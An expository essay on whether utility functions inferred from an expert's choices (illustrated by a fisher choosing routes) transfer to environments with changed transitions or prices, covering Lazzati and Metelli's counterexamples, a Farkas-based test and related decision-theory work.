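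Lazzati and Metelli add a second version in which the possible returns do differ. Route a₂ now pays 0.001 on the first day, in the source as well as in the target, so the reward function is still the same in both. Every return from a₂ is therefore 0.001 higher:

| | Returns from a₁ | Returns from a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.251, 0.751 |
| Target | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.001, 1.001 |

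They extend the two utilities by making each of these slightly higher returns worth 0.001 more than the return just below it. For example, U(0.251) is 0.011 under both, and U(1.001) is 1.991. In the source, the expected utility of a₂ rises to 0.016 under U₁ and to 0.501 under U₂, still well short of a₁ in both cases. In the target it is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 1.991 = 0.598,

which again lies between the 0.505 that a₁ is worth under U₁ and the 0.7475 that it is worth under U₂. The two utilities disagree as before.

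The payment of 0.001 breaks the earlier tie. Route a₂ now has an average return of 0.501 in the source, so a risk-neutral fisher would have taken it, and the observer can rule out risk neutrality. This does not help the observer decide between U₁ and U₂.

The two new returns, 0.001 and 1.001, also contribute almost nothing to the disagreement. Since the utility must increase, U(0.001) lies between 0 and 0.01, and U(1.001) lies between 1.99 and 2. The expected utility of a₂ in the target is therefore between 0.597 and 0.607, so a₂ still beats a₁ under U₁ and loses to it under U₂. Even an observer who learned the utility of both new returns would still need to know the fisher's utility for a return of 0.75, which was already possible before the transition model changed.

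## How can a change in the reward function do the same?

When the reward function changes, we expect the expert's behaviour to change too. If the price of cod collapses, a fisher who went after cod will probably go after something else. In utility learning, the observer knows both the old and the new prices, unlike a designer who adds a known bonus to an inferred reward function. The observer can therefore replace r with the new reward function r′, keep the inferred utility and recompute the best policy, assuming only that the expert's attitude to risk stays the same.

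But Lazzati and Metelli prove that the replacement can fail. As in their other counterexample, two utilities, U₁ and U₂, both make the expert's policy optimal in the source but share no optimal policy in the target. Here the two environments have the same transition model and differ only in the reward function.

### The same fish at different prices

The example has two stages and three states, and again only the first action matters. On the first day the fisher takes either route a₁, where she catches crab, or route a₂, where she catches mackerel. On the second day she reaches either a herring ground or a cod ground, with probabilities that depend on the route. The source and the target have the same probabilities and differ only in the value of each day's catch.

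| Catch | When she gets it | Value in the source | Value in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | First day on a₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mackerel | First day on a₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Herring | Second day, with probability 0.5 after a₁ and 0.9 after a₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Cod | Second day, with probability 0.5 after a₁ and 0.1 after a₂ | 1 | 0 |

Adding up the two days gives the return distributions:

| | Return 0 | Return 0.5 | Return 1 | Return 1.5 | Average return |
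|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, source | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a₂, source | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| a₁, target | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| a₂, target | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the source, the fisher takes a₁. With U(0) = 0, a fitting utility must satisfy

0.5·U(1) ≥ 0.9·U(0.5) + 0.1·U(1.5),

and multiplying by ten and rearranging gives

U(1.5) ≤ 5U(1) − 9U(0.5).

Lazzati and Metelli print this last inequality with ≥ in place of ≤. This is only a misprint, since the line before it in their proof is correct and the two utilities they then use satisfy the inequality with ≤ but not with ≥.

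The fisher chose route a₁, which has the lower average return and the larger spread, so she cannot be risk-neutral, and no utility that is concave from 0 to 1.5 can explain her choice. A moderate taste for risk can. Under the convex utility G²/2, for example, a₁ is worth 0.25 and a₂ is worth 0.225.

### Two utilities that differ by 0.1

Lazzati and Metelli choose two utilities that agree everywhere except on the value of a return of 1:

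| Utility function | U(0) | U(0.5) | U(1) | U(1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| U₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The right-hand side of the condition is 3.6 for U₁ and 3.1 for U₂, both well above 1.5, so both utilities fit comfortably. The expected utilities are:

| Utility function | a₁, source | a₂, source | a₁, target | a₂, target | Better route in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
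| U₁ | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.81 | a₂ |
| U₂ | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.72 | a₁ |

Every optimal policy in the target therefore starts with a₂ under U₁ and with a₁ under U₂, which completes the proof.

The new prices give the fisher a kind of choice she never faced at the old ones. Now a₂ has a 90% chance of returning 1 and a 10% chance of returning nothing, while a₁ is an even gamble between 0.5 and 1.5. Under U₁, she would prefer a certain return of 1 to that gamble, with an expected utility of 0.9 against 0.8. Under U₂, she would be indifferent between them, so even a small risk of getting nothing makes her prefer a₁.

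The increments of the utility make the gap in the evidence easier to see. Let Δ₁ be the rise from 0 to 0.5, Δ₂ the rise from 0.5 to 1, and Δ₃ the rise from 1 to 1.5. The fisher's choice in the source implies

4Δ₂ ≥ 5Δ₁ + Δ₃,

whereas a₁ is optimal in the target if

4Δ₂ ≤ Δ₁ + 5Δ₃.

So her behaviour shows that the middle increment is large compared with the other two, and her new choice depends on whether it is large enough to make her switch to a₂. The new prices turn every return G into 1.5 − G, so the best runs become the worst. This means that a₂ gives her the better chance of collecting the middle increment in the target, whereas a₁ did in the source. A risk-neutral fisher would switch from a₂ to a₁, but a fisher who took a₁ at the old prices may or may not have a reason to switch.

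An observer who assumed a convex utility would see no ambiguity. Under every convex utility, the even gamble between 0.5 and 1.5 is at least as good as a certain 1, and therefore better than a 90% chance of 1, so a₁ is the best route. But U₁ fits the fisher's behaviour just as well, and it is convex at first and then concave, since its middle increment is 0.8 and its top one is 0.6. If U₁ is her true utility, the observer will confidently predict the wrong route.

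### How close the utilities can be

Suppose the observer somehow knows that U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, so that only U(1) is missing. The fisher's choice in the source then requires

0.5·U(1) ≥ 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.24,

which means that U(1) is at least 0.48. In the target, a₂ is better if

0.9·U(1) > 0.5 × (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.8,

which means that U(1) is above about 0.889. Any value from 0.48 up to (but not including) 1.5 fits the fisher's behaviour, and the best route changes well inside that range.

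Two almost identical utilities can therefore make different actions optimal. If U(1) is 0.888, a₂ is worth 0.7992, which is less than the 0.80 for a₁. If U(1) is 0.889, a₂ is worth 0.8001, which is more. In the example with the changed transition model, U₁ and U₂ were much further apart, with values of 0.02 and 0.99 for a return of 0.75, but a change in the transition model does not require such a large gap. The best route in that example switches when U(0.75) is 0.388, so values of 0.38 and 0.40 would also have led to different routes.

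Confusing two close utilities cannot cause a large loss, though. Switching from one to the other changes any policy's expected utility by at most d, the largest gap between them, so an observer who plans with the wrong one loses at most 2d. Here d is 0.1. The observer loses 0.01 if she plans with U₂ when the fisher's true utility is U₁, and 0.08 in the opposite case.

The observer doesn't know how close the inferred utility is to the true one. If the true U(1) is 1.4, planning with U₂ still sends the fisher along a₁, for an expected utility of 0.80 instead of 1.26. If it is 0.5, planning with U₁ sends her along a₂, for 0.45 instead of 0.80. All these values of U(1) are consistent with what she did at the old prices.

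### Returns that the old prices could not produce

As before, the four possible returns are the same in the source and the target, and Lazzati and Metelli add a version in which some returns are new. In that version's target, the reward for mackerel is 0.001 instead of 0, so a₂ leads to returns of 0.001 and 1.001, neither of which was possible in the source. They set the utility of 0.001 to 0.001 and make the utility of 1.001 higher than that of 1 by 0.001. Route a₂ is then worth about 0.811 under U₁ and 0.721 under U₂, while a₁ is still worth 0.80 under both.

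In that version, the new returns are so close to old ones that they hardly matter. Most price changes produce returns further from the old ones. If the reward function stays the same, every return is a sum of the same rewards, but new prices can produce returns anywhere on the scale.

Suppose that all the source prices fall by half. Route a₁ now leads to a return of 0 or 0.5, with equal probability, and a₂ leads to 0.25 with probability 0.9 and to 0.75 with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the observer knows the fisher's utility at all four of the old returns and that the values are those of U₁. Route a₁ is then worth 0.05. The value of a₂ depends on U(0.25) and U(0.75), which the observer doesn't know:

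| U(0.25) | U(0.75) | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.029 | a₁ |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.095 | a₂ |

Both rows are consistent with U₁ at the old returns and with a strictly increasing utility. Halving every price would not change the best route for a risk-neutral fisher, but it can for any other fisher, because it moves all the returns to a different part of the utility curve.

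### One problem with two causes

Given a utility function, a policy's expected utility depends only on its return distribution. The transition model and the reward function therefore affect an expected-utility maximiser's choice only through the return distributions they jointly make available. If a change in where the fish are and a change in their prices lead to the same new set of return distributions, the inferred utility is used to choose from the same set in both cases.

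Either kind of change can produce each counterexample. A change in the transition model can reproduce the one in this section if the fisher has three days. She catches nothing on the first day, while sailing out, and then spends two days on a ground that yields 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 a day, so her possible returns are again 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the fish move between seasons in the right way, her two routes have the source's return distributions from the table above in the first season and the target's in the second, while all prices stay the same.

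The earlier counterexample, in which a₂ first led to returns of 0.25 and 0.75 and later to 0 and 1, can also be produced by changing the reward function and leaving the transition model fixed. In this version, a₂ leads to one of ten small grounds, each with probability 0.1, and a₁'s grounds are separate. At the old prices, five of the ten yield 0.25 and five yield 0.75. At the new prices, seven yield nothing and three yield 1. The return distributions are the same as in the original example.

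Because the transition model and the reward matter only through the return distributions they produce, one might try to transfer the expert's return distribution instead of a utility. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, treat this distribution as expressing the expert's attitude to risk. They look for a policy whose return distribution is as close as possible to the expert's in Wasserstein distance, which for returns is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. If the distance is at most ε, the imitator's average return falls short of the expert's by at most ε. The average over the worst fraction α of outcomes differs by at most ε/α, so a small enough ε also keeps the imitator's exposure to bad results close to the expert's.

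Matching the expert's return distribution is a sensible goal in the environment where the expert acted, which is its proposed use. It would be a poor guide after a price change, because that distribution depends on the available options as well as on the expert's attitude to risk. The fisher's old distribution was an even chance of 0 or 1. At the new prices, a₂ is at a distance of 0.4 from it and a₁ at 0.5, so matching would select a₂ whether her true utility is U₁ or U₂. If the new prices instead offered one route with exactly her old distribution and another that paid 0.5 more in every case, matching would select the first, even though every increasing utility would favour the second.

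### Does the attitude to risk itself carry over?

The counterexample assumes that the fisher has one utility function for income from both cod and herring. A change in the reward function often changes what people are paid for as well as how much they get, and their attitude to risk may change with it. Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, cite studies of insurance choices in which the risk attitudes inferred from different markets or contracts were only imperfectly correlated. But they point out that these studies do not separate people's attitude to risk from the value they place on the outcomes.

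Dillenberger and Lu separate the two by comparing gambles whose prizes are equally good when they are certain. In their example, someone values a holiday in Rome at $3000, one in New York at $2950 and one in Barcelona at $2800, and is risk-neutral about money. Under expected utility, an even chance of Rome or Barcelona must be worth $2900, less than New York. But the person might prefer the gamble because they enjoy uncertainty about cities more than uncertainty about money, in which case no single utility function can represent their preferences.

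Their model divides prizes into domains and gives each domain its own curve. It uses that curve to convert the risk within a domain into an equally good certain value, then averages these values across domains, weighting each by its domain's probability. Suppose Barcelona is worth 0, New York 0.75 and Rome 1. With a linear curve, an even gamble between Barcelona and Rome is worth 0.5, less than New York. If the curve for cities is the fourth power instead, the gamble is worth (½)^¼, or about 0.84, more than New York.

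The domains may not be obvious in advance. The same person might treat mountain holidays like money and only city holidays differently. Dillenberger and Lu show that, apart from some special cases, an analyst can infer which prizes belong together from choices between lotteries with at most three prizes. They suggest using this to decide whether an estimate of risk aversion from one setting, such as health insurance, may be used in another, such as investments. Unless the outcomes belong to the same domain, the analyst has to estimate risk aversion again.

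If cod and herring income passed this test, the observer could be sure that the same utility function governs the fisher's choices at both sets of prices. The observer would still have to find out whether it is U₁ or U₂.

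## When does the observed behaviour settle the choice in a new environment?

An observer can identify the best policy in the target environment without knowing the expert's true utility if the same policy is optimal there under every utility that fits the expert's behaviour. This policy may differ from the one the expert followed in the source environment.

The fisher's route a₁ leads to four grounds, worth 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, with equal probability. She preferred it to route a₂, which led only to the two middle grounds. Now suppose the fish move, so that a₂ leads to the best ground with probability 0.6 and otherwise to empty water. Someone who had never watched her could not tell which route she would prefer, because a₂ offers a better chance of a full catch but a₁ offers a better chance of catching anything, 75% against 60%.

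Her earlier choice answers the question. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether she faces the old season or the new one, and compare taking a₁ in both seasons with taking a₂ in both:

| | Return 0 | Return 0.25 | Return 0.75 | Return 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ in both seasons | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a₂ in both seasons | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Compared with taking a₁ in both seasons, taking a₂ in both moves five percentage points of probability from a return of 0 to a return of 1 and changes nothing else, so it is better under every increasing utility. In the old season a₁ was at least as good as a₂, so a₂ must be better in the new season.

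This reasoning works for every utility that fits her behaviour, so an observer who plans with any of them will send her along a₂, which is the kind of transfer that advocates of inferring utilities hoped for. An observer who copies her old route will keep her on a₁, and she then loses 1.194 − 0.7475 ≈ 0.45 if her true utility is U₂.

### The general test

The same reasoning gives a test for any two policies α and β in a target environment. List all the returns that are possible in the source or the target, together with 0 and H, as G₀ < G₁ < … < Gₙ, and let Δᵢ again be the rise in utility from Gᵢ₋₁ to Gᵢ. For each policy π that the expert rejected in the source, write down the differences

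dᵢ = Pᴱ(G ≥ Gᵢ) − P^π(G ≥ Gᵢ).

As before, a utility fits if Σ dᵢΔᵢ ≥ 0 for every rejected policy. For the new choice, write down the corresponding differences

eᵢ = P^α(G ≥ Gᵢ) − P^β(G ≥ Gᵢ),

with both probabilities taken in the target. Policy α is at least as good as β under a given utility if Σ eᵢΔᵢ ≥ 0. This holds for every fitting utility exactly when one can write

e = λ₁d⁽¹⁾ + … + λₘd⁽ᵐ⁾ + s,

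where d⁽¹⁾, …, d⁽ᵐ⁾ are the lists of differences for the m rejected policies, and no weight λⱼ and no entry of s is negative. Each entry sᵢ stands for a shift of probability from the return Gᵢ₋₁ up to Gᵢ. In words, the new difference must be a combination of differences that the expert has already approved and of shifts to higher returns, which everyone approves.

If e has this form, then Σ eᵢΔᵢ is a sum of terms that are zero or positive under every fitting utility. The converse follows from Farkas' theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities. In the version given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Motzkin transposition theorem*, a vector b is a non-negative combination of the columns of a matrix A exactly when bᵀy ≥ 0 for every vector y with Aᵀy ≥ 0. Here y is the list of increments, b is e, and the columns of A are the observed differences and the upward shifts.

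So if e does not have the required form, there is a list of non-negative increments that satisfies all the source inequalities but makes β better than α. Some of these increments may be zero, which the model does not allow, but mixing in a small amount of the expert's true utility makes them all positive and keeps β better than α. A failed test therefore yields a specific utility that explains everything the expert did and for which α is the wrong choice.

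If α passes against every other policy in the target environment, it is optimal under every utility that fits the observed behaviour. If no policy does, any policy the observer picks is suboptimal under at least one of those utilities.

### The two counterexamples

Both of Lazzati and Metelli's counterexamples fail the test in both directions. Each entry below is the chance of collecting an increment on a₁ minus the chance on a₂. When the fish move, the increments are the rises in utility from 0 to 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. When prices change, each increment covers half a unit of return, from 0 to 1.5.

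| | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved fish, source | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Moved fish, target | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| New prices, source | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| New prices, target | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

For the moved fish, a₁ fails because the second row is not a non-negative multiple of the first plus upward shifts. Any such combination has a third entry of at least zero, and the third entry here is −0.05. For a₂, the signs in the second row are reversed, so the middle entry is −0.20. No combination can produce that either, because the fisher's choice between the old routes did not depend on the middle increment.

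For the new prices, a₁ fails because its middle entry is −0.4. Route a₂ comes closer, because reversing its signs gives a middle entry of 0.4, as in the source. Matching that entry allows at most one copy of the source difference, which brings the third entry down to only −0.1. Reaching the target's −0.5 would take five copies.

### Lotteries and consistent choice

Decision theorists studied the same question for choices between lotteries long before it was studied for MDPs. In 1975 Peter Fishburn found the exact condition under which a finite list of such choices fits expected utility, which Lim and Strzalecki (2026) restate in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*. Each observed choice gives a vector of differences, the chosen lottery's probabilities minus the rejected lottery's. Some utility function explains all the choices as strict preferences exactly when no weighted average of these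 vectors is zero.

A test of consistency can also show whether the old choices settle a new one. They do if adding the opposite choice to the list would leave no utility that fits. Lim and Strzalecki derive a condition of this kind for increasing utilities, which they call cancellation. It combines observed choices with improvements in the same way as the test above. They also show that a linear program can check consistency in time that grows only polynomially with the number of choices and prizes, although in an MDP the number of rejected policies can be enormous.

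Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, showed that a person's choices either fit expected utility or are "ex ante dominated for some prior". The prior gives the probability of each decision the person may face, and the choices are dominated if another way of choosing would give a better overall lottery. If the fisher took a₁ in both seasons, the coin toss would be such a prior.

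Such conclusions depend on expected utility theory. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) tests a weaker theory, in which preferences over lotteries must be consistent with one another and respect improvements but need not come from averaging a utility function. Under that theory, the fisher could take either route in the new season. Neither route improves on the other at every level of return, and the coin-toss argument no longer holds because it relies on averaging her utility over the two seasons.

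### Changes that do no harm

Suppose the fish move less drastically, so that a₂ leads to the four grounds with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, in order of value. The difference between the routes is now (−0.15, 0, 0.15), which is 0.6 times the source difference. Route a₁ therefore passes the test, with λ = 0.6 and no upward shifts.

The new a₂ sends the fisher to the grounds of a₁ with probability 0.4 and to the old grounds of a₂ with probability 0.6. In the first case, her choice of route makes no difference. In the second, she faces the same choice as before, and her behaviour has already shown that she prefers a₁. The advantage of a₁ shrinks from 0.49 to 0.294 under U₁ and from 0.2475 to 0.1485 under U₂, but it stays positive under both.

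The test guarantees that a₁ is a best choice, but not that every best choice under every fitting utility is equally good for the expert. For example, the risk-neutral utility also fits the fisher's behaviour, and under it the two routes are equally good both before and after the change. An observer who has inferred that utility might break the tie in favour of a₂, and a fisher with utility U₂ would then lose the full 0.1485. The same problem can arise when the environment doesn't change, and breaking ties in favour of a policy that passes the test prevents it. Lim and Strzalecki avoid it by treating every observed choice as a strict preference, which would rule out the risk-neutral utility here.

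A change of this kind doesn't alter the choices of an expert who maximises expected utility, but it often alters those of real people. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Lim and Strzalecki discuss, only 20% of people preferred an 80% chance of 4 to a certain 3, but 65% preferred the 4 when the chances were 20% for the 4 and 25% for the 3. The differences in probability between the second pair of lotteries are a quarter of those between the first, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers the 4 in one case also prefers it in the other. Random errors could account for part of the gap, because people more easily misjudge a smaller difference in expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki therefore propose replacing the 80% chance of 4 with a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.2, 3 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. The difference in expected utility between this gamble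 and a certain 3 is the same as in the second pair, so errors of the same size would affect both choices equally.

#### Improvements to the chosen policy

A change is also harmless if it only improves what the expert chose or worsens what the expert rejected. An option improves if its chance of reaching any given level of return stays the same or rises, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Levy (1992), in *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, dates the first uses of this idea to 1932, although economists did not develop it extensively until 1969–1970.

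In the example with the crab and the cod, the fisher took a₁, where she catches crab on the first day, and rejected a₂, where she catches mackerel. If the price of crab rises, every return on a₁ rises and a₂ is unchanged. If the price of mackerel falls, a₂ gets worse and a₁ is unchanged. In both cases every utility that fits her choice still favours a₁, with λ = 1 and the upward shifts coming from the price change.

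Her behaviour does not settle the choice after a small cut in the price of cod, because she may catch cod on either route. If the price falls from 1 to 0.9, a₁ returns 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, and a₂ returns 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 1.4 with probability 0.1. Suppose that U(0.5) = 0.1, U(1) = 0.9, U(1.4) = 1.4 and U(1.5) = 1.5, which fits her behaviour at the old prices. Route a₂ is then worth 0.23. If U(0.9) is 0.89, a₁ is worth 0.445 and is still better. If U(0.9) is 0.11, perhaps because she has a payment of 1 due, a₁ is worth only 0.055 and a₂ is better. Her behaviour at the old prices is consistent with both values of U(0.9), because a return of 0.9 was impossible then.

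#### Deterministic targets

If the target's transition model is deterministic, every increasing utility transfers, even those that don't fit the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the optimal policies are then the same as a risk-neutral agent's.

So an observer who wants to plan for the expert in a deterministic world doesn't need to have watched the expert at all.

Even a little noise in the target environment can remove the guarantee. Suppose one route returns 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, while another returns 0.9 for certain. Consider two utilities that both have U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1.9, but the first has U(0.9) = 0.1 and the second has U(0.9) = 1.89. The risky route is worth 1.881 under either utility, so it is better under the first and slightly worse under the second. If the source environment was deterministic, both utilities fit whatever the expert did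 there. An observer who plans with the second utility when the first is true loses 1.781 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the loss from the opposite mistake is only 0.009.

### Assumptions about the shape of the utility

When the test fails, an observer may want to assume more about the utility than that it increases. Lim and Strzalecki state a version of the test for any convex class of utilities, meaning a class that contains every weighted average of its members. This version only replaces shifts to higher returns with all changes that are improvements under every utility in the class. For increasing concave utilities, these also include changes that reduce the spread of returns without lowering the average.

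The table shows what four common assumptions do to the two counterexamples. An exponential utility is proportional to e^(cG) − 1, with c > 0 for an agent who seeks risk. (If c is negative, the sign is reversed, and the agent is risk-averse.)

| Assumption | Moved fish: which utilities fit | Best route in the target | New prices: which utilities fit | Best route in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
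| Concave | Only those that are linear from 0 to 1 | a₁ | None | – |
| Convex | All | a₁ or a₂ | Some | a₁ |
| Exponential | All risk-seeking ones | a₁ if c is below about 6.5, a₂ if it is above | None | – |
| Power, U(G) = 2(G/2)ᵏ | All with k ≥ 1 | a₁ if k is below about 5.6, a₂ if it is above | k between about 1.5 and 3.6 | a₁ |

#### Concave utilities

For the moved fish, the three increments cover 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 units of return. A concave utility never gets steeper, so Δ₁ ≥ ½Δ₂ ≥ Δ₃. The fisher's choice in the source implies Δ₃ ≥ Δ₁. Both conditions can hold only if Δ₁ = ½Δ₂ = Δ₃, which makes the utility a straight line from 0 to 1.

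This conclusion restores transfer to any target whose returns lie between 0 and 1. For example, it implies that she should sail out for an even chance of 1 rather than stay inshore for a certain 0.4, even though a return of 0.4 never occurred in the source. Settling this example requires both concavity and her choice of a₁. Even together, they do not settle choices that involve returns above 1, where the utility can still curve.

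But the conclusion depends on a coincidence, because a fisher with a concave utility would have taken a₁ only if she were exactly indifferent between the routes. In Lazzati and Metelli's second version of the example, where a₂ yields an extra 0.001, no concave utility fits her behaviour. If she took a₁ season after season, an observer would have better reason to doubt that her utility is concave than to believe that it is exactly linear.

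#### Convex utilities

Under a convex utility the inequalities are reversed, Δ₁ ≤ ½Δ₂ ≤ Δ₃, so Δ₃ ≥ Δ₁ always holds. Every convex utility therefore explains the fisher's choice in the source, and the observer learns nothing from it about which convex utility she has. Her choice in the target also remains unsettled, because a mildly convex utility favours a₁, while one that is steep enough between 0.75 and 1 favours a₂.

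Convexity does settle the choice in the example with the new prices, because every convex utility favours a₁ there. The utility needs to be convex only over the returns that occur, from 0 to 1.5. U₂ meets this condition, with increments of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, but U₁ does not. Above 1.5, U₂ has to flatten to end at U(2) = 2.

#### Exponential and power utilities

A one-parameter family of utilities leaves much less room for disagreement. With exponential utilities, moving the fish causes a problem only if c is above about 6.5. Few observers would worry about that possibility, because a fisher with such a utility would give up a certain return of 0.89 for an even chance of 1 or nothing.

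The protection is weaker for other targets. If a₂ leads to the best ground with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3, the exponential utilities start to disagree about the best route at around c = 2.3. A fisher with that utility would turn down a certain 0.74 for the even chance, which is still a strong taste for risk but a much less bizarre one. As the probability approaches 0.5, the threshold falls to zero, so even a slight taste for risk can change the best route.

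With the new prices, no exponential utility can explain what the fisher did in the source. Writing t for e^(c/2), the condition 0.5·U(1) ≥ 0.9·U(0.5) + 0.1·U(1.5) reduces to

t² − 4t + 5 ≤ 0,

which is impossible because the left-hand side equals (t − 2)² + 1. Power utilities do fit if k is between about 1.5 and 3.6. All of these are convex, so they agree on a₁ in the target. Two families that both look like reasonable ways of describing a taste for risk can therefore treat the same choice very differently.

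### Do the assumptions bring in what the data do not show?

An obvious objection is that the observer is no longer learning from the expert, and in the two counterexamples this is largely right. Concavity settles the choice after the fish move without any evidence from the fisher's behaviour, because Δ₃ ≤ ½Δ₂ already makes a₁ the better route in the target. Convexity likewise settles the choice at the new prices without that evidence. Her behaviour provides only a check on the assumption. At the old prices it rules out concave and exponential utilities, and before the fish move it makes concavity look implausible.

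The check is still useful, and the fisher's choice between 0.4 inshore and an even chance of 1 shows that an assumption and a demonstration can sometimes together settle what neither settles alone. But a demonstration that is consistent with an assumption supports it only weakly. Every convex utility fits the fisher's first choice, but so do many non-convex ones.

Lim and Strzalecki examined choices13k, a large dataset of choices between randomly generated gambles in which people answered each question five times. They looked at 4,741 people who had answered at least two questions, and on each question they treated the option a person chose more often as that person's preference.

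| Assumption | People whose answers could contradict it | People whose answers did |
|---|---|---|
| Any utility function | 0 | 0 |
| Increasing | 2,035 | 414 (20%) |
| Increasing and concave | 4,335 | 1,791 (41%) |

The first column also shows how much we can learn about one answer from another. If every possible pattern of answers is consistent with an assumption, then under that assumption no answer can be deduced from the rest. This was true for 2,706 of the 4,741 people under the assumption that utility is increasing. The main reason is that the computer drew the prizes at random, so different questions almost never had a prize in common. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if prizes are drawn from a continuous distribution, any answers to any number of questions fit some utility function. An observer faces a similar difficulty when a price change replaces all the old returns with new ones.

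Assuming that utilities are concave as well as increasing more than doubles the number of people whose answers constrain one another, but two fifths of those people contradict the assumption. Some contradictions are probably slips. If we count only questions that people answered the same way all five times, the share of people who contradict the assumption falls to 9% for increasing utilities and 31% for increasing concave ones. Even so, an observer who assumes that everyone is risk-averse would be wrong about a large minority.

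The Milan laboratory survey gives a separate reason to be wary of exponential utilities. Under an exponential utility, the money someone has already earned never affects what they should do next, yet it affected the answers of 10 of the 15 participants.

One defence of the assumptions is that the basic test also makes some, namely that the expert maximises expected utility and that more is always better. Even the second is doubtful as a description of people. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms behind expected utility in an experiment. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from the independence axiom, which Kahneman and Tversky's experiment challenges, were small compared with failures to rank options consistently or to prefer better lotteries. Such failures matter more for predicting people than for acting on their behalf. Someone who sometimes picks the worse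 of two lotteries by mistake would presumably still want an adviser to pick the better one, but this does not excuse an adviser who assumes the wrong attitude to risk.

If an observer has to assume something about the shape of the utility function, it is better to make the weakest assumption that settles the choice than to adopt a whole family of utilities. At the new prices, a₁ is the best route if 4Δ₂ ≤ Δ₁ + 5Δ₃. This holds whenever the rise in utility from 0.5 to 1 is at most a quarter larger than the rise from 1 to 1.5, so the observer doesn't need to assume convexity. Someone who knows the fisher's circumstances, such as whether she has a debt to pay, may be able to judge directly whether the first rise is that small. The judgement would have to be fairly precise, because under U₁ the first rise is a third larger than the second.

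## How often, and how badly, do the fitting utilities go wrong?

Lazzati and Metelli's two counterexamples prove that some fitting utilities can lead to the wrong choice in the target, but not that many of them do, or that these failures leave the expert much worse off.

Lazzati and Metelli object to a similar gap in reward learning. Under an earlier framework, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, a problem is classed as prone to failure if even one reward function that fits the data is not equivalent to the others for the intended use, however small the difference. Lazzati and Metelli instead compute the loss under each fitting reward function and take the largest. One can do the same with utilities, and the two counterexamples are small enough to work out by hand.

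### What share of the fitting utilities chooses each route?

Infinitely many utilities fit the expert's behaviour, so we can only say what share of them go wrong if we choose a probability distribution over them. A simple choice is the uniform distribution over the increments, which makes every way of dividing the total rise of 2 among them equally likely.

When the fish move, the fisher's choice depends on x, the combined utility of the two middling returns divided by the utility of a full catch. Under the uniform distribution, x behaves like the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that such a sum is below t is t²/2, for t up to 1. Utilities fit her behaviour if x is at most 1, which is true of half of them. They make a₂ the best choice in the target if x is below 0.2, which is true of 2% of them. So a₂ is the best choice under 4% of the fitting utilities, and a₁ is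 the best choice under the other 96%.

The 4% figure depends heavily on the target that Lazzati and Metelli picked. If a₂ leads to the best ground with probability q, where q is between 0.25 and 0.5, the threshold is 4q − 1 and the share of fitting utilities under which a₂ is chosen is (4q − 1)². Raising q from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the share from 4% to 36%.

In the new-prices example, a utility fits the fisher's behaviour if 4Δ₂ ≥ 5Δ₁ + Δ₃, and it makes a₂ the better route in the target if 4Δ₂ > Δ₁ + 5Δ₃. The probabilities are easy to calculate because uniformly distributed increments have the same proportions as independent exponential draws. The first condition holds with probability 16/45, and both hold together with probability 16/63. Therefore, under 45/63 = 5/7 of the fitting utilities, or about 71%, she should switch from a₁ at the old prices to a₂ at the new ones. Under the other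 2/7, she should stay with a₁.

These shares are not error rates, because which utilities are wrong depends on the true one. If the fisher's true utility is among the 4%, then 96% of the fitting utilities give her the wrong route. If we draw the true and the inferred utility independently from those that fit, they lead to different choices about 8% of the time after the fish move and 41% of the time after the price change.

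### The choice of distribution

Even with a uniform distribution, the share choosing a₂ depends on which returns the observer includes. After the fish move, a return of 0.5 is impossible in both environments, so its utility affects nothing. If the observer includes it anyway, the increment from 0.25 to 0.75 splits into two. The distribution is still uniform over the increments, but the extra increment makes a very small Δ₂ less likely, and the share choosing a₂ drops from 4% to 0.8%.

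The share for the new prices changes less when the observer splits every half-unit step into two quarter-unit steps, falling from 71% to 67%. But it falls to zero if the observer considers only convex utilities, because a₁ is the best choice under all of them.

Lazzati and Metelli prove a related result about a common assumption in IRL, that all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 are equally likely. This distribution can make some policies more likely than others to be optimal, so it favours some behaviour before the expert has been observed. They construct a distribution that gives every deterministic policy the same weight in the source environment, but the weights may become unequal again in a different environment.

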